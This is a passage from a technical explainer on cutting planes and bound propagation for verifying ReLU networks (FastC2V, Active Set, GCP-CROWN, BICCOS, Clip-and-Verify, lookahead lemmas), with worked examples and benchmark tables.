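1. **Backward pass.** Start with the expression to be maximised and go through the neurons from last to first. Replace each post-activation with its upper inequality if its coefficient is positive and with its lower inequality if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to maximise over a box.
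2. **Forward pass.** Start from the maximising input and compute a value for every neuron, treating the inequalities used in the backward pass as equations.
3. **Swap.** Run the single-neuron separation algorithm at this point. Wherever it finds a violated inequality, put that inequality in place of the neuron's upper inequality.
4. Repeat the backward pass and keep the better of the two bounds.

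The backward pass yields only a bound and an input, but separation requires values for all the neurons, so a forward pass computes the rest. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the resulting point is optimal for the linear program with two inequalities per neuron. Each pass takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights.

The four-ReLU network from the OptC2V example shows the steps. With interval bounds, the task is to bound y₂ + y₄ + 1 from above. The initial inequalities come from DeepPoly, an established bound-propagation method. It takes the upper inequality from the triangle and uses y ≥ 0 as the lower one if |l| ≥ |u|, or y ≥ p otherwise. The backward pass first replaces y₄:

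y₂ + y₄ + 1 ≤ 2.5 − y₁/2 + (4/3)y₂

Because y₁ now has a negative coefficient, the backward pass uses its lower inequality y₁ ≥ −x₁ + x₂ + 1, while for y₂ it uses the upper inequality y₂ ≤ 0.75 − 0.75x₁. This gives 3 − x₁/2 − x₂/2, whose maximum is 4, at x = (−1, −1). The forward pass then computes y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 and y₄ = 1.5. Separation yields the inequality y₄ ≤ 2 − (2/3)y₁, which this point violates, and a second backward pass with that inequality lowers the bound to 23/6. Both bounds equal those of the linear program and were computed without a solver.

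The two methods do not always give the same bound, because FastC2V discards the old inequality while a linear program keeps both. The new inequality for y₄ is tighter than the triangle's only where y₁ + 2y₂ > 3. Elsewhere it is looser, so a swap can make the overall bound worse. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found no improvement from more than one iteration of swapping, and suggest this trade-off as a possible reason. Their experiments use one iteration.

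The table compares FastC2V with DeepPoly and the full triangle program on the networks used for OptC2V. It gives the number of certified images among the first 1,000 and the average seconds per image.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | Seconds, DeepPoly | Seconds, FastC2V | Seconds, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 50.5 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 385.6 |
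| MNIST 6x200 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 2.4 | 25.2 | 218.2 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 5.6 | 57.2 | 2,824.7 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 | 274 | 242 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 | 691 | 743 | 7.4 | 16.3 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 | 390 | 373 | 2.8 | 15.3 | 38.1 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and was 1.5 to 49 times as fast. So using two well-chosen inequalities per neuron often certifies more images than using all three sides of the triangle. This is not guaranteed, and on ConvBig the triangle program certified 52 more images. FastC2V certified fewer images than OptC2V on every network, though only eight fewer on CIFAR-10. On 9x200 it certified 136 fewer but took under a minute per image instead of almost an hour.

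### Multipliers for a few of the inequalities

A verifier that keeps several inequalities per neuron has to set a weight for each one. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) set these weights for the single-neuron family with the indicator z. The full dual problem has one such weight, or multiplier, for each of the family's exponentially many inequalities. But a multiplier of zero has no effect on the bound, so their solver, Active Set, stores multipliers only for a small set of inequalities and treats all the others as zero.

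Active Set first runs 500 iterations on the dual of the big-M relaxation, with no extra inequalities. After that, each iteration has two steps. With the multipliers fixed, the expression to be minimised is linear in the inputs, post-activations and indicators, and the only remaining constraints are the ranges of the individual variables. Each variable therefore goes to whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller. The solver then updates every stored multiplier:

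β ← max(0, β + η × violation)

Here η is a step size, and the violation is the left side of the inequality minus its right side at the minimising point. The update increases the penalty on violated inequalities and reduces it on slack ones. In their experiments, De Palma and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each variable.

Every 450 iterations, the solver runs the separation algorithm at its current minimising points and adds two inequalities per neuron, up to a limit of seven. These points differ from the ones in OptC2V. Even with the best multipliers, the minimising point is generally not optimal for the linear program, so there is no theoretical reason to wait for convergence before running the algorithm. In practice, adding inequalities early tended to give better bounds in the same time. The choice of inequality mattered much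 more. Choosing members of the family at random gave bounds only slightly better than the triangle's.

Memory and time per iteration grow in proportion to the number of stored inequalities. Each inequality is stored with a mask that records which inputs belong to its set I, so adding one inequality to every neuron in a fully connected layer requires a combined mask as large as the layer's weight matrix. A convolutional layer reuses a few weights across the whole image, but the masks differ from position to position, so De Palma and colleagues had to write a special convolution routine for them.

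Their second solver, Saddle Point, avoids the growth in memory by using only certain sums over the multipliers, whose size is proportional to the number of neurons. At each iteration, it updates these sums with the most violated inequality for each neuron. This requires limiting the total of each neuron's multipliers, and too low a limit weakens the bound. Saddle Point did worse than Active Set in short runs, but the gap narrowed in longer runs.

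De Palma and colleagues tested the bounds on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training at ε = 5/255. Their baseline was Gurobi, with the most violated single-neuron inequality added once for each neuron. After 600 iterations, Active Set had better average bounds than Gurobi in about a twentieth of the time. Part of the speedup came from running Active Set on a GPU and Gurobi on four processor cores, but Active Set also produced better bounds in less time without the GPU. On an MNIST network it needed 2,500 iterations for a similar relative improvement, and the single-neuron inequalities helped less there. Because the baseline has only one round of cuts, the comparison does not show how close Active Set came to the optimum of the linear program with the whole family of inequalities.

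A tighter bound is not always worth the extra time. De Palma and colleagues also used their solvers inside branch and bound on 100 robustness problems for a network with 3,172 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit per problem. Active Set with 100 iterations timed out on 7% of the problems, while Gurobi with one cut per neuron timed out on 15%. Gurobi solved fewer subproblems on average (1,572, versus 10,449 for Active Set), partly because its bounds were tighter and partly because it timed out more often. Raising Active Set's iterations from 100 to 600 reduced the average time from 415 to 360 seconds, but raising them to 1,650 increased it to 463.

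### GCP-CROWN: arbitrary cuts in bound propagation

FastC2V and Active Set rely on the form of the single-neuron inequalities. Most cuts that CPLEX generates link several layers and contain indicators, so neither method can use them. Zhang and colleagues designed GCP-CROWN to accept any linear inequality in the variables p, y and z from any layers.

Each cut gets a multiplier of at least zero. For neuron j, let Hⱼ, Gⱼ and Qⱼ be the coefficients of pⱼ, yⱼ and zⱼ in the cuts, multiplied by the cuts' multipliers and added up. Let D be the same weighted sum of the cuts' right sides. GCP-CROWN then computes a lower bound on

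margin + Σ(Hⱼpⱼ + Gⱼyⱼ + Qⱼzⱼ) − D

by working backwards from the output. Suppose it has reached a layer and knows the coefficient cₖ of every pre-activation pₖ in the next layer. Since pₖ is a weighted sum of this layer's post-activations, the total coefficient of yⱼ is

aⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼcₖ + Gⱼ

where wₖⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k. The constant terms of the weighted sums go into the bound directly. The next task is to replace yⱼ and zⱼ with an expression in pⱼ alone. In an equivalent form of the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, without the index j, the rules are:

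| Neuron | New coefficient of p | Constant added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | a + H | 0 |
| Always off | H | 0 |
| Unstable, a ≥ 0 | αa + H | the smaller of 0 and Q |
| Unstable, a < 0 | −π + H | lπ, with two exceptions below |

Repeating this for each layer leaves a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum over the box is the bound. If a cut contains network inputs, their coefficients are added to this function.

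In the third row, the coefficient is positive, so bounding the minimum requires a lower bound on y. The bound y ≥ αp is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The best slope α depends on the rest of the network, so GCP-CROWN optimises it for each neuron. In the two-neuron example, α affects the bound when β is above 1. With β = 1.5, α = 1/2 gives an upper bound of 1.5, while α = 0 and α = 1, the slopes that DeepPoly chooses between, both give 2.

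When a is negative, the minimum needs an upper bound on y, and the big-M formulation has two: y ≤ uz and y ≤ p − l(1 − z). GCP-CROWN gives weight π to the second and the remaining weight, −a − π, to the first. It chooses π so that the terms in z cancel:

π = (−au − Q)/(u − l)

If no cut contains z, then Q = 0, and this is the same elimination that produced the triangle's upper inequality. If the formula gives a negative number, the best z is 0, so π and the constant are both 0. If it gives more than −a, the best z is 1, so π is −a and the constant is Q. The verifier therefore never has to store or search for values of z.

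The earlier dependency example, with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) and the cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, shows the formula at work. To maximise y₁ + y₂, GCP-CROWN minimises −y₁ − y₂. Both neurons have a = −1, l = −3.5, u = 0.5 and Q = β, so π = (0.5 − β)/4 as long as β is at most 0.5. The two constants add up to −7π, and D is β. The remaining term is −π(p₁ + p₂), which is at least π because p₁ + p₂ is never above −1. The lower bound on −y₁ − y₂ is therefore

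−7π + π − β = −0.75 + 0.5β

As β rises from 0 to 0.5, the upper bound on y₁ + y₂ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the true maximum of the sum. For larger β, π stays at 0 and the upper bound is β.

The recursion uses only multiplications, additions and comparisons, so software for training neural networks can run it on a GPU and compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every α and β. GCP-CROWN raises the bound by gradient ascent, keeping each α between 0 and 1 and each β nonnegative. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam. The bound is valid after every step. Setting every β to zero recovers ordinary bound propagation, so the best bound with cuts is never worse than the best without them. The same kind of multiplier can also enforce the constraints that branch and bound adds when it splits a neuron.

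### Where the formula falls short of the linear program

Even the best α and β may give a looser bound than the linear program with the same cuts. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula fixes the weights of the big-M inequalities separately for each neuron, without regard to the other dual variables. The gap can be large enough to prevent certification.

Suppose a neuron has bounds l = −1 and u = 1, but its pre-activation p is never positive, so z ≤ 0 is a valid cut. A second neuron computes p + 2, which is always positive, and the margin is 2.5 minus its output, or 0.5 − p. If the relaxation of the earlier layers lets p reach 1, the lower bound on the margin without the cut is −0.5. In the linear program, the cut forces y ≤ uz ≤ 0, and since p ≤ y, p ≤ 0 as well. The bound rises to 0.5, which certifies the input.

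GCP-CROWN cannot reproduce this argument. The margin does not depend on the first neuron's output y, so a = 0, and the cut contributes only Q = β. The third row of the table then adds a constant of 0 and leaves the coefficient of p unchanged, so the bound stays at −0.5 for every α and β. The linear program combines an upper inequality, y ≤ uz, with a lower one, y ≥ p, but the recursion never uses both for the same neuron. Writing the cut as p ≤ 0 fixes this example, because the multiplier then acts on p directly and β = 1 gives a bound of 0.5. In general, a verifier would have to optimise the weights of all the inequalities, which adds variables and work per step.

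### Linear constraints on GPUs since 2025

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) keeps GCP-CROWN's GPU-based bounding but derives the cuts from the verifier's own search, so it no longer depends on a mixed-integer solver to find useful ones.

Another line of work uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. As Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify*, verifiers usually compute l and u once at the start and then optimise only the final bound, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. The cuts then tighten the margin but not the triangles. *Clip-and-Verify* also updates the hidden bounds, with little computation. It uses constraints on the network's inputs, which bound propagation already produces because each backward pass ends with a linear function of the inputs.

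With one constraint, the method finds the best multiplier exactly. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that x₁ + 2x₂ is a lower bound on some pre-activation. Its minimum over the box is −3. With the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and multiplier β, the expression becomes (1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂, and its minimum over the box is

−|1 − β| − |2 − β|

This function rises from −3 at β = 0 to −1 at β = 1, stays there until β = 2 and then falls. Its slope changes only at values of β where the coefficient of some input is zero, so the algorithm sorts these values and finds the one where the function stops rising. Zhou and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to the greedy algorithm for a fractional knapsack problem, the same kind of problem that single-neuron separation solves.

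With several constraints, the algorithm optimises one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. The result can depend on the order of the constraints and may fall short of the optimum, but it is always valid. Zhou and colleagues compared this GPU algorithm with Gurobi's dual simplex method, stopped after ten iterations. The GPU algorithm took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi 2.47, with similar mean errors in the bounds (0.00085 and 0.0007, respectively).

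An even faster version uses each constraint to shrink the input box and recomputes all the hidden bounds over the smaller box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the bounds this way takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds. But a box cannot represent a constraint that only cuts off a corner. In the example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 still allows each input to take any value between −1 and 1, so the box does not shrink and the bound stays at −3.

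*GEAR* (2026) extends the combination of linear bounds and Lagrange multipliers from neural networks to general nonlinear optimisation problems with continuous, bounded variables. Classical solvers for these problems typically solve a linear program for each box in their search. GEAR instead uses the multipliers to compute a lower bound and to test whether a box contains any feasible point, and it can process thousands of boxes in one GPU step.

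## Combining cuts with branch and bound

In the four-ReLU network, single-neuron cuts gave an upper bound of 23/6 on the output and tighter values of l and u gave 3.5, but the true maximum is 3. Branch and bound gets there with one split. The verifier treats the two states of the fourth neuron separately and solves a linear program for each:

- If the neuron is on, y₄ equals its pre-activation −1.5y₁ + y₂ + 0.5, so the output is 2y₂ − 1.5y₁ + 1.5. Since y₂ ≤ 0.75 − 0.75x₁ and y₁ ≥ −x₁ + x₂ + 1, this is at most 1.5 − 1.5x₂, and therefore at most 3.
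- If the neuron is off, y₄ = 0 and the output is y₂ + 1, which is at most 2.5.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the larger bound, 3, holds for all inputs. If the margin is 3.7 minus the output, its lower bound rises to 0.7, the true minimum.

Larger networks usually need many splits. The verifier keeps a tree of *subproblems*, with the original problem at the root, and each split replaces one subproblem with two. Once a subproblem has a positive lower bound on the margin, it is proved and the verifier stops splitting it. The input is certified against that rival class when no unproved subproblems remain. With n unstable neurons, the tree can have 2ⁿ leaves, and stopping one level earlier everywhere halves that number. A modest improvement in the bound can therefore save a lot of work, if the cuts do not make each bound too slow to compute.

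### Where in the tree a cut is valid

An inequality that is valid at the root stays valid in every subproblem, because a split only removes behaviours of the network. A verifier can therefore generate cuts once and use them throughout the tree.

A cut that is valid in one subproblem may not be valid for the original problem. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron of the four-ReLU network, y₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 0.5). When this neuron is off, y₂ = 0 and the fourth pre-activation is 0.5 − 1.5y₁, so y₄ ≤ 0.5 is valid because y₁ ≥ 0. The cut can fail when the neuron is on, as at x = (0, −1), where y₄ = 1.

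An indicator can turn such a local inequality into a global one. The linear programs gave an upper bound of 1.25 on the fourth pre-activation for all inputs, so

y₄ ≤ 0.5 + 0.75z₂

is valid everywhere. It has its full strength where z₂ = 0 and merely repeats the global bound where z₂ = 1. The alternative is to store the local inequality with its own part of the tree. That is awkward on a GPU, which bounds many subproblems in one batch and works best if they all share the same list of cuts.

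### Solver cuts at the root, splits on the GPU

Zhang and colleagues built their complete verifier around cuts that are valid everywhere. They had noticed that Gurobi, given tight values of l and u, solved some problems that the specialised verifiers could not, with far fewer branches. Its cuts often settled a problem with almost no branching. But Gurobi computes each bound slowly, so their verifier takes the cuts from a mixed-integer solver and branches with GCP-CROWN, their bound propagation method that accepts arbitrary cuts.

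Cut generation and branch and bound run at the same time, so a slow solver does not hold up the search. One CPLEX process per rival class works on the root problem on the CPU, with branching switched off. Branch and bound starts immediately on the GPU. At each iteration, it collects any new cuts CPLEX has found and applies them to all later bounds. If CPLEX finds no cuts, the verifier behaves like β-CROWN, the version of bound propagation that handles splits but not cuts.

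Most verifiers bound the worst subproblems first. When there are more subproblems than fit in a batch, Zhang and colleagues instead start with those whose lower bounds are highest, which need few cuts or none. Because the cuts arrive gradually, splitting the hardest subproblems early would create many new ones while the cuts were still weak. For the same reason, the verifier deals with the easiest rival classes first, which gives CPLEX more time to work on the hard ones.

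The oval20 benchmark has three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table compares β-CROWN, Gurobi with tight bounds, and GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts. Times and branch counts are averages, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds.

| Network | Method | Seconds | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | β-CROWN | 118.23 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Base | Gurobi | 335.50 | 8,523 | 3% |
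| Base | GCP-CROWN with cuts | 4.07 | 2,581 | 0% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78.32 | 116,913 | 2% |
| Wide | Gurobi | 203.87 | 2,030 | 0% |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN with cuts | 3.02 | 2,095 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.69 | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | Gurobi | 76.90 | 1,364 | 0% |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN with cuts | 3.87 | 111 | 0% |

Adding cuts reduced the average time on the Base network by a factor of 29, mostly because of three properties on which β-CROWN timed out after an hour. These timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and it averaged about 10.5 seconds on the other 97 properties. The cuts therefore helped most on properties that branching alone did not finish within the hour. On the Deep network, where β-CROWN was already fast, the verifier with cuts used more branches and saved less than two seconds.

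The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties and a time limit of 720 seconds. At most 27 of the properties can be true, because attacks found counterexamples to the other three. The best entries in the 2021 verification competition proved 11, and Gurobi with tight bounds proved 15. GCP-CROWN with cuts proved 23 according to the paper's table, but 22 according to its text. The table's figure is probably right, because the table also lists timeouts on 13.33% of the properties, or four of the 30, and subtracting these and the three counterexamples leaves 23.

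Two other verifiers in the comparison also add inequalities that link neurons. MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with PRIMA's joint inequalities for neurons in one layer, proved 10 properties. Venus2, the successor of the dependency-based verifier Venus, proved 17. The verifiers differ in much more than their cuts, so these results only suggest that the solver's cuts are the strongest. Comparing GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN better isolates the effect of the cuts, because the two share code and a branching rule.

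### Turning proved subproblems into cuts

CPLEX has to process the whole network before it can produce cuts, which takes too long for large networks. Cuts can also come from the search tree. When a verifier proves a subproblem, this shows that a particular combination of on and off states contains no counterexample. Ordinary branch and bound discards this information, but BICCOS, the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, writes it as an inequality in the indicators.

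Suppose the verifier has proved a subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

Suppose a proved subproblem has k splits, each fixing one neuron on or off. Each neuron fixed on contributes zᵢ to a sum, and each neuron fixed off contributes 1 − zᵢ. The sum equals k only if all k neurons are in their fixed states, so the cut requires it to be at most k − 1.

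These cuts resemble the dependency cuts of Botoeva and colleagues, but they may exclude real behaviours of the network, so they are not strictly valid inequalities. In the four-ReLU example, with a margin of 3.7 minus the output, suppose the verifier first proves the case where the fourth neuron is on. The cut is then z₄ ≤ 0. The smallest remaining margin is 3.7 − 2.5 = 1.2, which is higher than the true minimum of 0.7 and so is not a lower bound on the margin. It still supports a certificate, because every behaviour that the cut removed had already been proved safe. However, such a cut applies only to the margin used in that proof, and a verifier must not reuse it for another rival class. A dependency that holds for every allowed input can be reused for all rival classes.

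### Why the cuts need shortening

The full cut never changes a bound within the tree that produced it. Any other open subproblem is on the opposite side of one of the k splits. The term for that neuron is then 0 and the other k − 1 terms add up to at most k − 1, so the cut always holds. In the example, the subproblems with neuron 1 on have z₁ = 1, so z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 does not constrain z₃.

Cuts with many terms are weak even in a new search tree. The relaxation's solution violates a cut with k terms only when those terms average more than 1 − 1/k. For a cut from ten splits, the fractional indicators must therefore match the excluded combination by more than 90% on average.

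BICCOS therefore looks for splits that the proof did not need. If neuron 3 being off was enough to prove the subproblem, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1. This implies the longer cut and also fixes neuron 3 in the half of the tree where neuron 1 is on. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give each split on the path a score equal to the rise in the lower bound when the verifier made that split.
2. Keep every split whose constraint has a positive multiplier in the current bound. Among the others, drop those with low scores. In the experiments, the threshold was the median score.
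3. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits.
4. If it is still positive, add the shorter cut.

Step 3 is necessary because a split with a multiplier of zero may still be needed. Removing the split also restores the neuron's relaxation, which may loosen the bound. The procedure can be repeated on the shorter list, but the experiments used one round, and only during the first 40 iterations of branch and bound.

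BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts. For example, it derives z₁ ≤ 0 from z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ ≤ z₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 2z₁ ≤ 1, or z₁ ≤ 1/2. Since z₁ is an integer, this bound can be rounded down to 0, as in a Chvátal–Gomory cut.

Cuts also change the order of the search. Without them, subproblems don't affect one another, and verifiers often search depth-first to save memory. BICCOS instead searches the tree level by level, because proved subproblems near the root have few splits and so provide cuts with few variables early in the search.

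Before the main search, BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees that begin with different splits. A cut that is useless in its own tree may tighten the bounds in another, where the verifier has split other neurons. The experiments used five rounds, each splitting the 50 most promising subproblems into 400 new ones. The verifier then keeps the tree it expanded most often and the cuts from all the trees.

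### A correction for fixed indicators

The original GCP-CROWN bound formula covers neurons that are stable from the beginning, which have no indicator, and unstable neurons, whose indicator can take any value between 0 and 1. Splitting a neuron fixes its indicator at one value, but the indicator still appears in the cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* warns that the original formula could give incorrect results in this case.

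In a subproblem with neuron 1 on, z₁ is 1, so the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 does not restrict neuron 3. But if the formula treats neuron 1 as stable and omits its indicator, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1. This is false in general, and the resulting bound could certify an input that has a counterexample.

The correction adds two rules to the recursion. As before, a is the coefficient of the neuron's post-activation, and H and Q are the weighted coefficients of p and z in the cuts. The numbers μ and τ are nonnegative multipliers for the split constraints p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0.

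| Split | New coefficient of p | Constant added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fixed on | a + H − μ | Q |
| Neuron fixed off | H + τ | 0 |

In the example, the constant Q restores the missing term for z₁ = 1. These rules let the whole batch use the same list of cuts, so there is no need to rewrite every cut for each subproblem.

### What BICCOS gained

The table gives the number of properties proved with no cuts (β-CROWN), with CPLEX's cuts, and with BICCOS. All three ran on the same hardware. The last column gives the upper limit on the number that can be proved, based on attacks.

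| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the last two benchmarks, whose networks have millions of parameters, CPLEX returned no cuts and could not solve even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds. BICCOS generated well over 100 cuts per hard property on these networks and proved six more properties than β-CROWN on the first of the two and five more on the second. These gains are small compared with the 43 properties on cifar100-2024 that BICCOS did not prove and no attack refuted.

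The largest improvement was on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. Verified accuracy was 47.5% without cuts, 49.0% with solver cuts and 54.5% with BICCOS, against an upper limit of 65.0%. The 54.5% result comes from a setting that automatically chooses whether to add solver cuts and multi-tree search. BICCOS's own cuts gave 52.0%, and multi-tree search raised this to 52.5%, so much of the advantage over solver cuts alone came from combining the two kinds of cuts. Multi-tree search made little difference elsewhere, and on cifar100-2024 it reduced the number of proved properties from 125 to 123.

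Solver-generated cuts still work better on small networks. On oval22, BICCOS without solver cuts proved 22 properties, while solver cuts alone proved 25. BICCOS had far fewer cuts to work with. On the related oval21 benchmark, it found about 150 per hard property, while CPLEX found more than 5,600.

On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv, the average number of subproblems for hard properties fell from 63,810 without cuts to 28,559 with solver cuts and 18,614 with BICCOS's own cuts. On another network, CNN-A-Mix-4, the average rose from 1,566 to 26,609. Each average covers only the properties that the method proved, so proving a few very hard ones can raise a method's average.

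Shortening the cuts took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties, and the extra trees took another 2 to 10 seconds. That is too long for a property that branching would resolve in five seconds. A further test compared the cuts themselves by running a mixed-integer solver with the BICCOS cuts and no GPU. The solver was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks tried.

Later reruns of the same method gave lower figures. Zhou and colleagues obtained 51.0% with BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv and 121 properties on cifar100-2024. The gain on CNN-B-Adv therefore depends on hardware and settings, and figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

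### Constraints that hold below a split

*Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues' method for tightening the bounds on hidden neurons on a GPU, can take its input constraints from the branch-and-bound splits. Each split restricts a hidden neuron, and bound propagation can translate this into a restriction on the inputs.

Suppose the verifier fixes the fourth neuron of the four-ReLU network on, so that −1.5y₁ + y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0. Replacing y₁ with its lower inequality and y₂ with its upper one shows that the left side is at most 0.75x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.25. Any input in this subproblem must therefore satisfy

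x₂ ≤ x₁/2 − 1/6

The first neuron's pre-activation is −x₁ + x₂ + 1, and its upper bound at the root is 3. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box to fit the constraint. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at most 1/3, and the upper bound falls to 7/3. *Complete clipping* maximises the pre-activation under the constraint itself and gets 4/3, at x = (−1, −2/3). This bound holds only below the split, because the first pre-activation is 3 at x = (−1, 1), where the fourth neuron is off.

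Each further split adds another constraint, so the hidden bounds keep improving as the search goes deeper. Zhou and colleagues recommend always applying relaxed clipping, the faster of the two. On large networks they reserve complete clipping for neurons that a branching score marks as important. The method combines easily with cuts, as the numbers of proved properties show:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping | Clipping and BICCOS | Upper limit |
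|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

On the two benchmarks with the largest networks, clipping alone gained more than BICCOS alone, and combining them gained the most. On oval22, cuts helped more than clipping. These results fit the earlier finding that cuts and tight hidden bounds can only partly replace each other.

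Some problems have so few inputs that verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons, and the useful constraint then comes from the output. If bound propagation shows that the margin is at least some linear function of the inputs, only the part of the box where this function is zero or negative can contain a counterexample. The verifier therefore clips the box to a smaller one around that part. It splits the box first because clipping each half works better than clipping the whole.

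Complete clipping can greatly reduce the number of subproblems. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural network controllers, it reduced the number from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping lowered it to 1,166 seconds. In the hardest test, a stability property of a drone controller, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours.

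### Learned conflicts and Benders-style cuts

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes PICID, the method that the CPU-based verifier Marabou uses to learn cuts from proved subproblems. When a subproblem's constraints contradict one another, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some nonnegative combination of them adds up to an impossible inequality such as 0 ≤ −1. A split with weight zero in this combination is not needed for the contradiction, so the learned cut can omit it.

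In the earlier dependency example, the two pre-activations add up to at most −1, so fixing both neurons on leads to a contradiction. The proof uses only these two splits and the bound on x₁, so the learned conflict is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 regardless of the subproblem's other splits. BICCOS has to choose heuristically which splits to drop and then compute a new bound, but here the splits to drop are the ones the proof doesn't use.

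A conflict records only that one combination of states is settled, whereas a *Benders cut* also gives a bound as a linear function of the indicators. Benders decomposition, a standard technique in mixed-integer programming, fixes the indicators, solves the remaining linear program and keeps the multipliers of its dual solution. Changing the indicators changes only the constants in this program, so the same multipliers give a valid bound for every other setting.

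In the four-ReLU network with interval bounds, the fourth neuron has l = −4 and u = 2. Solving with z₄ = 1 and with z₄ = 0 gives

output ≤ 7 − 4z₄

output ≤ 2.5 + 2z₄

Each inequality gives the exact bound for the case in which it was derived, 3 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The margin is 3.7 minus the output, so a counterexample needs an output of at least 3.7. The first inequality then requires z₄ to be at most 0.825, and the second requires it to be at least 0.6. Since z₄ is either 0 or 1, it cannot satisfy both, so no counterexample exists. Rounding 0.825 down to 0 gives z₄ ≤ 0, the same cut that BICCOS would infer from proving the on case.

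If z₄ may be fractional, both inequalities allow an output of 4 at z₄ = 0.75, which is the bound the triangle program already gives. Benders cuts therefore do not tighten the relaxation they come from, but they become useful when the verifier branches on the indicators or rounds them. Because l and u appear as coefficients of the indicators, loose values make each inequality weak away from the indicator setting that produced it.

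### Lemmas from lookahead

All these methods learn from subproblems that the search has already visited. Davis and Wu also gather information in advance, a practice they borrow from solvers for Boolean logic. Before branching, their method fixes each unstable neuron first on and then off, and runs a quick, limited bound computation for each of the two states. This can have several results:

- If fixing the neuron on leads to a contradiction, the neuron must be off everywhere.
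- If fixing it on makes another neuron stable, the method records an implication such as "if neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off".
- For any other neuron, the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds are valid without assuming either state, and they may be tighter than the old ones.

At every subproblem, a Boolean solver searches the graph of implications for contradictions. If the states fixed so far are inconsistent, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing a bound. When the search proves new facts about the whole problem, the method probes the remaining unstable neurons again.

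The graph also shortens the cuts from BICCOS and PICID. If a cut excludes neurons 1, 2 and 3 all being on, and neuron 1 being on implies that neuron 2 is on, then neuron 2 can be removed from the cut. When the graph cannot shorten a cut, the method fixes the cut's states one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and computes a quick bound after each. If a contradiction appears early, the states fixed up to that point form a shorter cut.

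Davis and Wu added all this to Marabou with PICID and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Before | With lookahead lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (language processing) | 242 | 266 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 |
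| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 |

Marabou gained much more than α,β-CROWN. But it found fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP (575 instead of 596), so the total number of problems it solved there hardly changed. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in counterexamples to chance, because the lemmas change the search order and a single counterexample can end the search.

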